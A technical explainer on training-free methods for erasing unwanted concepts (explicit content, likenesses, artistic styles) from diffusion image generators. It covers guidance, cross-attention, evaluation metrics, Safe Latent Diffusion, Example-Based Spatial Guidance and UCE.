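# Training-free methods for removing unwanted concepts from image generators

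## How text-to-image models use a prompt, and how concept removal is measured

Text-to-image models turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Many of them are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. Developers train them on large collections of captioned images from the web. Stable Diffusion, the openly released model on which researchers test most removal methods, was trained on 2.32 billion English image-text pairs. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) points out that its developers kept images that the collection's creators had flagged as potentially inappropriate. With the right prompt, the model can therefore produce pictures of real people, explicit scenes and imitations of living artists' styles.

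Concept erasure is the attempt to remove a trained model's ability to draw one concept while leaving its other abilities intact. The target concept is the person, style, object or kind of content to be removed. A retained concept is anything the model should still draw as before. A neighbour concept is a retained concept close to the target in meaning or looks, such as another dog breed when the target is one breed.

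Likenesses, explicit imagery and artistic styles are the usual targets for removal because such images can harm people who had no part in making them. A fake photograph can deceive viewers or humiliate the person it shows, and a close imitation can undercut an artist. Models also produce explicit images when the prompt doesn't ask for them. When Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "Japanese body", over 75% of the images showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35% across 50 countries. An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps, which produce nude pictures of real people, has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's announcement that month, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*.

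### From noise to image

Stable Diffusion follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues. An encoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and a decoder turns a latent back into pixels. The diffusion process runs entirely on latents, which saves a lot of computation.

A further network, the U-Net, learns to undo noise. During training, developers mix a clean latent $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

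$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards zero as the step number $t$ rises, so $z_t$ is almost pure noise at high $t$. The U-Net receives $z_t$, $t$ and the encoded prompt $c$. Training adjusts its weights to minimize the squared error between its output $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$ and the true noise $\epsilon$.

To make a new image, the program draws pure noise and runs the U-Net on it repeatedly, often about 50 times. Recovering a whole image from static in one pass is too hard, so each pass removes only some of the noise. In the widely used DDIM sampler, each step estimates the clean latent from the predicted noise $\hat\epsilon$ and then moves to the next lower noise level:

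$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat\epsilon$$

The prompt affects the picture only through $\hat\epsilon$. A removal method can therefore change the encoded prompt, the computation inside the U-Net, or $\hat\epsilon$ itself.

*Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 settles the overall shape of an image in the first few steps and fills in texture later. The prompt mainly affects the early steps. Removing it from the later steps barely changed the images and reduced the computation needed to generate them by about a quarter. An edit that starts at the first step can therefore change the whole composition, but by the later steps the target's outline may already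 be in place.

### Guidance: combining two noise predictions

In practice $\hat\epsilon$ comes from two predictions. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to work both with and without a condition, by blanking the condition at random in some of the training examples. At each generation step the sampler runs the network once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and combines the results:

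$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big)$$

The difference in brackets is the change that the prompt makes to the prediction, and the guidance scale $s$ multiplies it. At $s=0$ the prompt has no effect, at $s=1$ the result is the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect. If the network predicts 0.2 for one number in the latent without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)$, with $w = s-1$, so the "guidance strength" reported for the same setting can differ by one between papers. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains that stronger guidance makes images match the prompt more closely but reduces their variety.

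A negative prompt uses the formula to keep something out of an image. It replaces the empty prompt with the unwanted words, so that the difference points away from them. Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024) observed in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* that this often also changes the structure and style of the rest of the image.

### The prompt as a row of tokens

A text encoder first converts the prompt into numbers. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks trained together to place a caption and its picture close to each other in a shared space. The encoder cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), puts a start token in front, and adds end tokens until the row holds 77 tokens. *STEDiff* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "a man riding a bicycle", which becomes one start token, five content tokens and 71 end tokens. The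 encoder represents each token by a token embedding, a vector of 768 numbers.

CLIP's text encoder computes each token's embedding from that token and the ones before it. The start token therefore holds no information about the prompt, while an end token can hold all of it. CLIP's training reinforces the end token's role because, as *ReFACT* (2023) explains, it compares captions with images through that token. The filler positions also pick up meaning because CLIP's encoder lacks the mask that language models normally use to exclude filler, according to *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024).

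This is why the simplest removal method, deleting the unwanted word's embedding, fails. Given the prompt "a man without glasses", Stable Diffusion usually draws glasses anyway. Li and colleagues set the embedding of "glasses" to zero, and the glasses still appeared. They also appeared when the researchers instead zeroed the embeddings of all the end tokens. Zeroing both removed the glasses but often changed other parts of the picture.

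It is less clear how the meaning is divided between content and end tokens. Yi and colleagues swapped the end tokens within 1,000 pairs of prompts, and the images tended to follow the prompt that supplied the end tokens, especially in shape. In *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) instead blanked one group of tokens at a time inside the U-Net, and concluded from example images that the content tokens carry more of the distinctive features. Both findings could hold if end tokens mostly determine the object and its outline while content tokens determine its particular look, but neither experiment tests that directly.

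*Padding Tone* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 2 and 3 and the FLUX models make little or no use of filler tokens. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that most erasure methods were developed on Stable Diffusion 1.x. A method that relies on how those versions use end tokens may therefore not work on newer models.

### Cross-attention

The prompt enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. Each layer has three learned matrices. One turns the features at every image position into a query, and the other two turn every token embedding into a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values stacked into $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the layer computes

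$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

For one image position, the layer takes the dot product of the position's query with the key of each of the 77 tokens and divides each result by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function turns these 77 scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output at that position is the weighted average of the 77 tokens' values. One token's weights over all positions form its attention map, which often roughly matches the shape of the thing the word names. Yi and colleagues found that the start token, which has no content, took more than 0.9 of the total weight, leaving less than 0.1 for the rest of the prompt.

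In *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization*, Tewel, Gal and colleagues (2023) proposed an interpretation of these layers that several removal methods rely on. In this interpretation, keys determine the attention maps and so mostly control where things appear, while values supply the features the layer adds at those places and so mostly control what appears. Tewel, Gal and colleagues wanted to teach a model new objects, such as a teddy bear called Hugsy, so they tied the keys to those of the general word "teddy" and learned new values for Hugsy's looks. Wang and colleagues cite the same interpretation as their reason for removing concepts from the values.

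The division is a useful approximation, because the same embedding feeds both keys and values, and the attention weights also determine how much each value contributes. Tewel and colleagues caution that replacing the vectors at a single word's position is not enough, because the text encoder has already mixed that word's meaning into the vectors for other words.

### Concepts as directions

Many training-free methods treat a concept as one or more directions in the space of these vectors and try to delete those directions. The projection of a vector onto a subspace is the part of the vector that lies in that subspace. Subtracting it leaves the part in the orthogonal complement, which is the set of all vectors at right angles to the subspace. For a single target direction $u$, the vector $v$ becomes

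$$v' = v - \frac{u^{\top}v}{u^{\top}u}\,u$$

With $u=(1,0)$, the vector $(3,4)$ becomes $(0,4)$. A neighbouring concept with the vector $(4,1)$ becomes $(0,1)$ and unintentionally loses most of its length. Much of the work on later methods aims to avoid this side effect.

A single vector rarely captures a concept, so researchers collect several embeddings and look for what they share. Singular value decomposition factors a matrix of these embeddings as $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, which gives a set of mutually perpendicular directions, each with a non-negative singular value that measures its strength. The directions with the largest singular values give the closest low-dimensional approximation of the matrix, and methods commonly take their span as the concept's subspace.

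Li and colleagues offer some evidence that the strong directions are the right ones to suppress. They decomposed a matrix made from the embedding of "glasses" and the end tokens. Setting the two largest singular values to zero removed the glasses, while setting the 70 smallest to zero left them in place. But the end tokens also describe the rest of the prompt, so those two directions are unlikely to represent glasses alone. The full method includes a separate step to protect the wanted content.

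### What "training-free" covers

Training here means gradient training, which adjusts a model's weights in many small steps that each reduce an error. The usual fine-tuned methods for comparison are ESD, MACE and SPM. ESD retrains the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) or the U-Net (ESD-u) to overwrite the target concept. MACE combines a weight edit by formula with small trained add-on matrices. SPM trains a tiny adapter for each concept that can switch on or off. Such training can be slow. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) found that SPM took 6,951 seconds to remove ten concepts on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

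"Training-free" has no agreed definition. In the narrowest sense, it means that the model's weights stay unchanged and extra code alters the computation only while the model generates an image. Safe Latent Diffusion and Wang and colleagues' AdaVD both work this way. Running the model without the extra code restores its original behaviour.

Other methods change the weights, but calculate the new ones directly from an equation. UCE, the standard example, solves a least-squares problem and writes the solution into the cross-attention layers. Shi and colleagues classify UCE as training-free, whereas Wang and colleagues classify it as training-based. Papers that report "the best training-free method" may therefore be comparing different sets of methods.

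A method that avoids gradients may still need images for preparation. GLoCE, for instance, has the model generate pictures of the target and of other concepts, records the internal features, and computes a small correction from their statistics. This usually takes much less compute than fine-tuning, but the result depends on which pictures are used.

Some authors use the term "training-free" more broadly. Zhang and colleagues apply it to STEDiff, a method for making images follow complex prompts, although STEDiff takes gradient steps on the latent during generation. Li and colleagues similarly optimise the text embedding during generation. Both methods keep the model's weights fixed but require gradient calculations for every image.

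### Measures of removal and preservation

A removal method has to do two things at once, and most evaluations score them separately. Target accuracy, $Acc_t$, is the share of images for target prompts in which a classifier still recognises the target, so lower is better. Retained accuracy, $Acc_r$, is the share of images for retained prompts in which the classifier recognises the right concept, so higher is better. Shi and colleagues combine them in a harmonic mean:

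$$H_o = \frac{2}{(1-Acc_t)^{-1} + (Acc_r)^{-1}}$$

If the target survives in 10% of images and retained concepts survive in 80%, $H_o$ is about 85%. If a method does almost nothing, so that the target survives in 90% of images and retained concepts in 100%, the ordinary average of the removal and retention rates is 55%, but $H_o$ is only 18%. *MACE* (2024) calculates a score for celebrities in the same way and calls it $H_c$. It also reports how many images contain a face at all, because with some methods the model no longer produces recognisable people when the prompt names an erased celebrity.

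These accuracies cover only concepts that the original model could draw reliably, not those it drew only now and then. Shi and colleagues tested 34 flower types, all of which Stable Diffusion draws consistently, and their celebrity prompts had to produce both people recognisably before any removal.

The remaining measures need a definition and a direction.

| Measure | What it computes | How to read it |
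|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | Cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image and for its caption | Higher: the image fits the text better |
| FID (Fréchet inception distance) | Distance between two sets of images, from the means and covariances of features in an image-recognition network | Lower: the sets are more alike |
| KID (kernel inception distance) | Distance between two sets of images, from average similarities of such features within and between the sets | Lower: the sets are more alike |
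| LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) | Distance between two single images in a network's features, fitted to human judgements | Lower: the images look more alike |
| NudeNet count | Number of exposed body parts that the NudeNet detector finds in a set of images | Lower: less nudity |
| Attack success rate | Share of adversarial prompts, built to bring back a blocked concept, that still yield it | Lower: the concept is harder to bring back |

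How to interpret a score depends on which images were used to compute it. A high CLIP score on ordinary captions, typically from the COCO photograph collection, suggests that the model still follows prompts. When the prompt names the target concept, a lower score may mean that the concept was removed or that the image was ruined. Schramowski and colleagues instead report a CLIP distance, for which lower is better. Their FID uses 30,000 COCO images and is 14.43 for unmodified Stable Diffusion. Shi and colleagues instead use KID to compare the edited model's images with the original model's, so a value near zero means that the edit changed little overall.

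Shi and colleagues interpret LPIPS in opposite ways for two tasks. When removing a celebrity, they mask out the person and want a low LPIPS over the rest of the picture, but when erasing an artist's style, they want a high one. A high value shows only that the picture changed, which is presumably why they also use GPT-5 to identify the style of each image.

Nudity figures are the hardest to compare across papers. Shi and colleagues count every NudeNet detection with a confidence of at least 0.6, including armpits, bellies and feet. Schramowski and colleagues use NudeNet to flag only exposed genitalia, and count an image as inappropriate if either NudeNet or Q16, a classifier trained on people's moral ratings of photographs, flags it. Both detectors make mistakes.

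### The I2P prompts

For explicit content, most papers take their prompts from Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues published with Safe Latent Diffusion. The set covers seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. The researchers chose 26 keywords and phrases for these categories and searched for each on Lexica, a site that collects images and prompts from Stable Diffusion users. They took the prompts behind the top 250 images for each keyword and removed duplicates.

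Lexica matches a search term to images by their closeness in CLIP's shared space, so the prompts did not have to contain the keyword. Of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from these prompts, 39% counted as inappropriate, with rates ranging from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. A filter on bad words would miss most of these images because many of the prompts look innocuous. An automatic toxicity rating flagged only 1.5% of the prompts.

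Only one of I2P's seven categories is sexual content, so a NudeNet count covers only part of the set's scope. The number of images generated per prompt also varies. Schramowski and colleagues generated ten, while Shi and colleagues generated one, using the random seed and guidance scale listed in I2P for that prompt.

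## Safe Latent Diffusion and Example-Based Spatial Guidance: steering each denoising step

Rearranging the guidance formula shows what a negative prompt does when it takes the place of the empty prompt. Let $d_c = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)$ be the change that the prompt $c$ makes to the prediction, and let $d_n$ be the change that the unwanted words $n$ make. The guidance formula then becomes

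$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,n) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,n)\big) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,d_c - (s-1)\,d_n$$

At the usual scale of 7.5, the sampler subtracts 6.5 times $d_n$ at every step and for every number in the latent, even if the picture would not have contained anything unwanted. This helps explain the side effects Li and colleagues observed. The strength can't be adjusted separately because $s$ also sets how closely the picture follows the prompt.

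Schramowski and colleagues also object that a service that fills the negative prompt with its own safety text takes away a tool users rely on for ordinary work.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) keeps the empty prompt and runs the U-Net a third time at each step, with a text describing what to avoid. The default text lists 20 terms, from "hate" and "harassment" to "brutality" and "cruelty". Schramowski and colleagues modelled it on the content policies of services such as DALL-E, and anyone running the model can edit it. SLD has no classifier, so it works only if the U-Net has learned what these words depict.

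The sampler subtracts a correction $\gamma$ from the prompt's direction:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,(d_c - \gamma), \qquad \gamma = \mu \odot d_n$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication number by number. The factor $\mu$ therefore has its own value for each number in the latent, and it determines where the correction applies and how strongly:

$$\mu = \begin{cases}\min(1,|\phi|) & \text{where } \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,n) < \lambda\\ 0 & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases} \qquad \phi = s_S\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,n)\big)$$

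The threshold $\lambda$ is a small positive number, and the safety scale $s_S$ is in the hundreds or thousands. The method aims to correct only those numbers that the prompt would move towards the unwanted content, but the condition for selecting them is rough. Because it depends on the sign of the difference, a number also passes when the prompt's prediction lies far below the unwanted one.

Suppose the network predicts 0.20 for one number with the empty prompt, 0.30 with the user's prompt and 0.32 with the unwanted text. Subtracting the third value from the second gives −0.02, which is below a threshold of 0.01, so the correction applies. With $s_S = 1000$, $|\phi|$ is 20, which the formula cuts to 1. The correction is then 0.32 − 0.20 = 0.12, and the guided value is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.12) = 0.05, instead of 0.95 without SLD. If the prediction with the unwanted text were 0.15, the difference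 would be +0.15, so the factor would be zero and the result would still be 0.95.

The published formula and the pseudo-code in the paper's appendix have $\max(1,|\phi|)$ where the formula above has $\min(1,|\phi|)$. With the maximum, the factor in the example would be 20, the correction 2.4 and the guided value about −17. This must be a mistake, because Schramowski and colleagues write that they clip the factor to avoid damaging the image, and that a larger $s_S$ merely sets more of the factors to 1, which is true only with the minimum. MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a version of SLD for the MindSpore framework, also caps the factor at 1. Its code sets this cap with "max=1.0", which may be how the wrong function got into the paper.

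Without the cap, SLD can remove people from images at scales well below its normal maximum of 5,000. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) removed the cap and raised the safety scale on 60 sexual prompts from I2P. At a scale of 500, between 33% and 85% of the images no longer contained a human figure, depending on SLD's other settings.

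### Warm-up, momentum and the four settings

SLD has two further controls over time. During a warm-up of $\delta$ steps the sampler computes the correction without applying it, so that the picture's composition can form undisturbed. A momentum term then strengthens the correction wherever it keeps pointing the same way. Counting steps $k$ from the start of generation, with $\nu_0 = 0$:

$$\gamma_k = \mu_k \odot d_{n,k} + s_m\,\nu_k, \qquad \nu_{k+1} = \beta_m\,\nu_k + (1-\beta_m)\,\gamma_k$$

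The average $\nu$ builds up during the warm-up, so an image that starts out badly gets a strong correction as soon as the warm-up ends. If $\mu \odot d_n$ stayed constant, $\gamma$ would settle at $1/(1-s_m)$ times that product. For $s_m = 0.5$ this doubles the correction, so capping $\mu$ alone doesn't keep the total correction within the same limit.

Schramowski and colleagues offer four settings. The table also gives each setting's share of images on I2P that Q16 or NudeNet flagged, and its FID on ordinary captions.

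| Setting | Warm-up $\delta$ | $s_S$ | $\lambda$ | $s_m$ | $\beta_m$ | Flagged images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SLD | – | – | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 9% | 18.76 |

Hugging Face's documentation for Diffusers, a widely used software library for diffusion models, gives the medium values for scale, warm-up and threshold as defaults. The weak setting removes superficial blood spatter but leaves severe injuries and nudity in oil paintings.

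The max setting lies outside the ranges that Schramowski and colleagues themselves recommend for warm-up, scale and threshold. Nearly every number should pass a threshold of 1.0, and at a scale of 5,000 a difference of 0.0002 is enough for the full factor. The result is close to a negative prompt, but the multiplier starts at 7.5 and can approach 15 through momentum, compared with 6.5 for an actual negative prompt. Schramowski and colleagues found that this setting often changes pictures about as much as a negative prompt does.

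Safe Latent Diffusion also reports that negative prompting removes less unwanted content than SLD, but its results support this only for SLD's two stronger settings. Using the same list of terms as a negative prompt reduced the share of flagged images to 18%, about the same as SLD's medium setting and much lower than its weak setting. At medium strength, SLD adds control over how much of the picture changes.

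The 9% for max is hard to interpret because Schramowski and colleagues estimate that the classifiers' false-alarm rate is also about 9%. Averages also don't show how bad the worst prompts are. For a user who tries 25 I2P prompts, they estimate that 96% of the images from the worst prompt would be flagged without SLD, and 60% with max.

On ordinary prompts, SLD appears to reduce image quality only slightly. In a user study, participants rated the SLD image as good as or better than the original in 62% to 64% of comparisons and preferred the original in the remaining 36% to 38%.

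### Why one unwanted direction changes harmless parts

The direction $d_n$ contains everything that distinguishes the model's prediction for "violence, nudity, drug use" from its prediction without a prompt. Images of these concepts probably include people, bare skin and perhaps dim light. Subtracting $d_n$ steers the image away from all of these features, including any the user legitimately asked for.

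Kil and colleagues argue that combining many kinds of harm in one text makes this worse, because the resulting direction is a compromise that matches no single harm well. A weak push along it leaves the harm in place, and a push strong enough to remove the harm also suppresses harmless features. SLD's factor $\mu$ gives only limited protection, because it compares the predictions one number at a time and carries no information about which of the 20 terms is present or which object a number belongs to. Moving away from "blood" also doesn't determine what should appear in its place.

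In their tests on 60 self-harm prompts from I2P, SLD at its max setting cut the share of images clearly depicting self-harm from 55% to 8%. It also raised the share of images with nothing related to the category, often not even a person, from 2% to 87%. Many of these may be good pictures of something else, but they are still a large change for a method meant to edit only the offending part.

### Negative guidance from images

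Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, replace the unwanted words with a set of unwanted images. Their method, Safe Denoiser, rests on a simple identity. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a noisy image comes from the unsafe part of the training data, and let $E$ be the expected clean image, given the noisy one. Then $E_{\text{all}} = (1-\pi)E_{\text{safe}} + \pi E_{\text{unsafe}}$, and therefore

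$$E_{\text{safe}} = E_{\text{all}} + \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\big(E_{\text{all}} - E_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

The correction grows as the picture comes to resemble the unsafe images and vanishes when it doesn't resemble them. According to *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), computing its exact weight would mean comparing the noisy image with most of the training set at every step, so any practical version has to approximate it.

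In *Safety-Guided Flow*, Kim, Kim and Park (2026) connect such methods with a technique that keeps robots away from obstacles. They conclude that negative guidance should be strong in an early window and fade to zero outside it. This fits the finding by Yi and colleagues that the prompt has most of its effect in the early steps, but it is hard to reconcile with SLD's warm-up, which withholds the correction in those same steps to protect the composition.

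### Example-Based Spatial Guidance

Kil and colleagues designed Example-Based Spatial Guidance (EBSG) to replace the single unwanted direction with several narrow ones, each with its own safe counterpart and region of the picture.

Someone first prepares a pack of examples for each target concept, sorted into visually distinct families. The pack for violence has four families: blood and gore, weapon attacks, physical combat and dramatic distress. Each family contains short unsafe phrases such as "blood splatter", a few unsafe images, and safe phrases such as "clean scene". The program converts these examples into CLIP embeddings and averages each of the three types separately within each family. The pack also includes a few general phrases for detecting the concept as a whole, which for violence are "violence", "bloody scene", "weapon" and "fight".

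**When to act.** At each step the program compares the direction of the user's prompt with the direction $d_h$ of the averaged detection phrases:

$$\text{CAS}_h = \cos(d_c, d_h) = \frac{d_c^{\top} d_h}{\lVert d_c\rVert\,\lVert d_h\rVert}$$

This concept-level alignment score is 1 when the two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. Guidance switches on when the score first exceeds a threshold, between 0.35 and 0.6 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and stays on until the image is finished. If the score never exceeds the threshold, the sampler runs without guidance. This gate uses a single check for the whole image, whereas SLD applies a separate check to each of thousands of numbers at every step.

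**Where to act.** Two probes then locate each family in the picture, using the cross-attention layers. For the text probe, the program feeds the family's unsafe phrases into these layers and records how strongly each image position attends to them. It rescales the resulting map so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1, and turns each value $A$ into a mask value:

$$M = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10\,(A-\beta)}}$$

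The threshold $\beta$ controls how much attention a position needs before the mask opens.

The image probe does the same with pictures. The program takes the encoding of an empty prompt and overwrites one token position per family with the family's average image embedding, which is possible because CLIP represents text and images in a shared space. The map shows how strongly each image position attends to that token. This probe is for prompts that avoid the telltale words, such as "a dark exchange in an alley" for a drug deal.

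For each family, the program keeps the higher of the two mask values at every position. It then applies a winner-take-all rule, assigning each position to the family with the highest value there and setting the other families' values to zero. If blood scores 0.7 at some position and weapons 0.4, the position is assigned to blood with a weight of 0.7.

The masks don't fully block guidance in the background. For four of the seven I2P categories, Kil and colleagues set the text probe's threshold to 0.10. The formula then gives a weight of 0.27 even where attention is lowest, so the background still receives more than a quarter of the full guidance. They acknowledge that this weight isn't exactly zero, but call it small.

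**The push.** For each family $f$, the program runs the U-Net on the averaged unsafe phrases $w_f^{\text{harm}}$ and on the averaged safe phrases $w_f^{\text{safe}}$, and adds the difference inside the mask:

$$\hat\epsilon' = \hat\epsilon + s_h \sum_f M_f \odot \big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, w_f^{\text{safe}}) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, w_f^{\text{harm}})\big)$$

Pairing unsafe phrases with safe ones should protect harmless content. "Naked body" and "clothed body" both describe a body, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels the body and leaves mainly the clothing. This works less well when the phrases share little. For example, one safe phrase for blood and gore is "empty room", and steering from a bloody wound towards an empty room may remove the person as well.

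The scale $s_h$ is large, from 7.5 for self-harm to 30 for harassment. If it is too large, the picture drifts towards the safe phrase. In an example from Kil and colleagues, a prompt for a nude woman on a sunny beach can produce a generic picture of a clothed person on a beach.

### What each part of EBSG contributes

Kil and colleagues tested EBSG on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 60 prompts from each of the seven I2P categories, chosen for high Q16 scores. A vision-language model rated the images. The safety rate is the share of images that still show relevant content and contain at most a partial violation. It averaged 35.0% for the unmodified model, 39.5% for SLD at max and 73.6% for EBSG. Among other combinations that left the model's weights unchanged, the best was Safe Denoiser with SAFREE, at 57.6%. SAFREE, which edits the prompt's embedding, scored 54.5% by itself, and adding Safety-Guided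 Flow to it lowered the average to 49.5%.

They then removed one part of EBSG at a time. In one version, they averaged all families of a concept into a single direction.

| Version | Mean safety rate | Clear violation | No relevant content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 35.0% | 63.1% | 1.9% |
| Full EBSG | 73.6% | 12.1% | 14.3% |
| Without the timing gate | 63.8% | 18.3% | 17.9% |
| Without the text probe | 65.7% | 18.3% | 16.0% |
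| Without the image probe | 65.0% | 16.4% | 18.6% |
| One pooled direction | 67.6% | 12.6% | 19.8% |

The pooled version most directly tests the argument against a single direction, and its results support that argument. Pooling hardly changed the share of clear violations, and nearly all of the six-point loss came from images that no longer showed anything relevant. Sorting the examples into families therefore seems to help mainly by preserving the scene. The benefit was largest for self-harm (58.3% with families against 46.7% pooled) and illegal activity (46.7% against 36.7%). Sexual content showed no benefit, with both versions at 98.3%.

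Removing the timing gate hurt performance the most, by almost ten points. Kil and colleagues attribute this to excessive intervention, which fits the drop in CLIP score on ordinary captions from 0.255 to 0.240. But excessive intervention doesn't obviously explain why clear violations rose from 3.3% to 35.0% in the shocking category. For illegal activity, constant guidance worked slightly better than the gate.

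The two probes are partly complementary. Without the text probe, the safety rate for harassment fell from 63.3% to 40.0% and that for illegal activity from 46.7% to 31.7%. Without the image probe, self-harm fell from 58.3% to 35.0% and violence from 88.3% to 71.7%. Kil and colleagues credit the image probe with EBSG's large lead over SAFREE on both hate and harassment. Their ablation supports this for hate but not for harassment, where the rate was marginally higher without the image probe, at 65.0%.

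The winner-take-all rule seems to matter little. When Kil and colleagues removed all seven concepts at once, the average was 73.1% with this rule, which picks one of 28 families at each position, and 73.3% with a softer rule that blends the families' pushes.

These differences are based on 420 images, one per prompt. Eight points is about 33 images, which is unlikely to be chance, but within a category a single image changes the result by 1.7 points. The reduced versions also kept the settings that Kil and colleagues had tuned for the full method, so retuning might have recovered some of the loss.

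### The work of building a pack

Kil and colleagues had a language model draft the packs from the concept's name and a few violating examples, then lightly edited them by hand. Packs that took less work performed nearly as well. The mean safety rate was 71.0% with only the family names as unsafe phrases, and 69.8% with one unsafe and one safe phrase per family, both written by a language model and left unedited. The method also needs few images. One per family was enough for sexual content, and for hate, using more than eight brought no further benefit.

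Tuning affected the results more than wording did. The 73.6% average was reached by setting the scale, the gate's threshold and the two probes' thresholds separately for each category. With shared settings, the average fell to 66.0%, about as large a loss as removing a probe caused. The 66.0% is the fairer figure for someone adding a new concept without test prompts, and it is still 8.4 points above SAFREE with Safe Denoiser. A pack can also leave out a kind of violation or reflect its maker's biases, and a high average on I2P wouldn't rule out either problem.

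The method is slow because, with four families, each step runs the U-Net about 11 times: once each for the prompt, the empty prompt and the gate, and eight times for the unsafe and safe phrases. Generating an image took 14.0 seconds on an RTX 3090 graphics card, compared with 2.6 for the unmodified model and about 9 for SLD. Cutting the steps from 50 to 10 reduced the time to 2.8 seconds but also lowered the mean safety rate to 60.2%.

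Outside harmful content, Kil and colleagues have tested EBSG only on the brands Coca-Cola, McDonald's, Nike and BMW. It suppressed the brand in 98.3% of images on average, compared with 92.9% for UCE. They haven't tested it on artistic styles or real people, where a safe counterpart is harder to choose. For example, a particular face has no counterpart as obvious as "clothed body" is for "naked body".

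## UCE, RECE and CURE: rewriting attention weights by formula

SLD and EBSG repeat their corrections at every step of every image, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can delete the extra code. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) instead changes the model's weights once, and the model then runs at its normal speed. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) calculate the new weights in less than a minute, using only text.

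UCE, RECE and CURE can rewrite attention weights by formula because a token's key $W_k c$ and value $W_v c$ are linear in its embedding $c$. UCE replaces $W_k$ and $W_v$ in every cross-attention layer and leaves the rest of the U-Net unchanged.

### UCE's objective and its solution

Let $W_0$ be one of the original matrices. Each target embedding $c_i$ in the set $E$ gets an anchor $c_i^*$, the embedding of a harmless concept that should take its place. A second set $P$ lists retained concepts. UCE looks for the matrix $W$ that minimizes

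$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W_0 c_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_0 c_j \rVert^2$$

The first sum pushes each target towards the key or value that its anchor had before the edit. Gandikota and colleagues map the name of an artist to "art", for example, and "nudity" to the empty prompt. The second sum penalizes any change in the output for a listed concept. Setting the derivative to zero gives

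$$W = W_0\Big(\sum_{E} c_i^* c_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The first bracket pairs each input with the input whose old output it should now produce. A target is paired with its anchor, and a retained concept with itself. The inverse of the second bracket corrects for overlap between the inputs. This inverse exists only if the listed embeddings span all 768 dimensions, so in practice both brackets also include a small multiple of the identity matrix, which also limits how much the weights change overall.

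With a single target $c$, and $N$ for the second bracket, the change is

$$W - W_0 = W_0(c^* - c)\,c^{\top}N^{-1}$$

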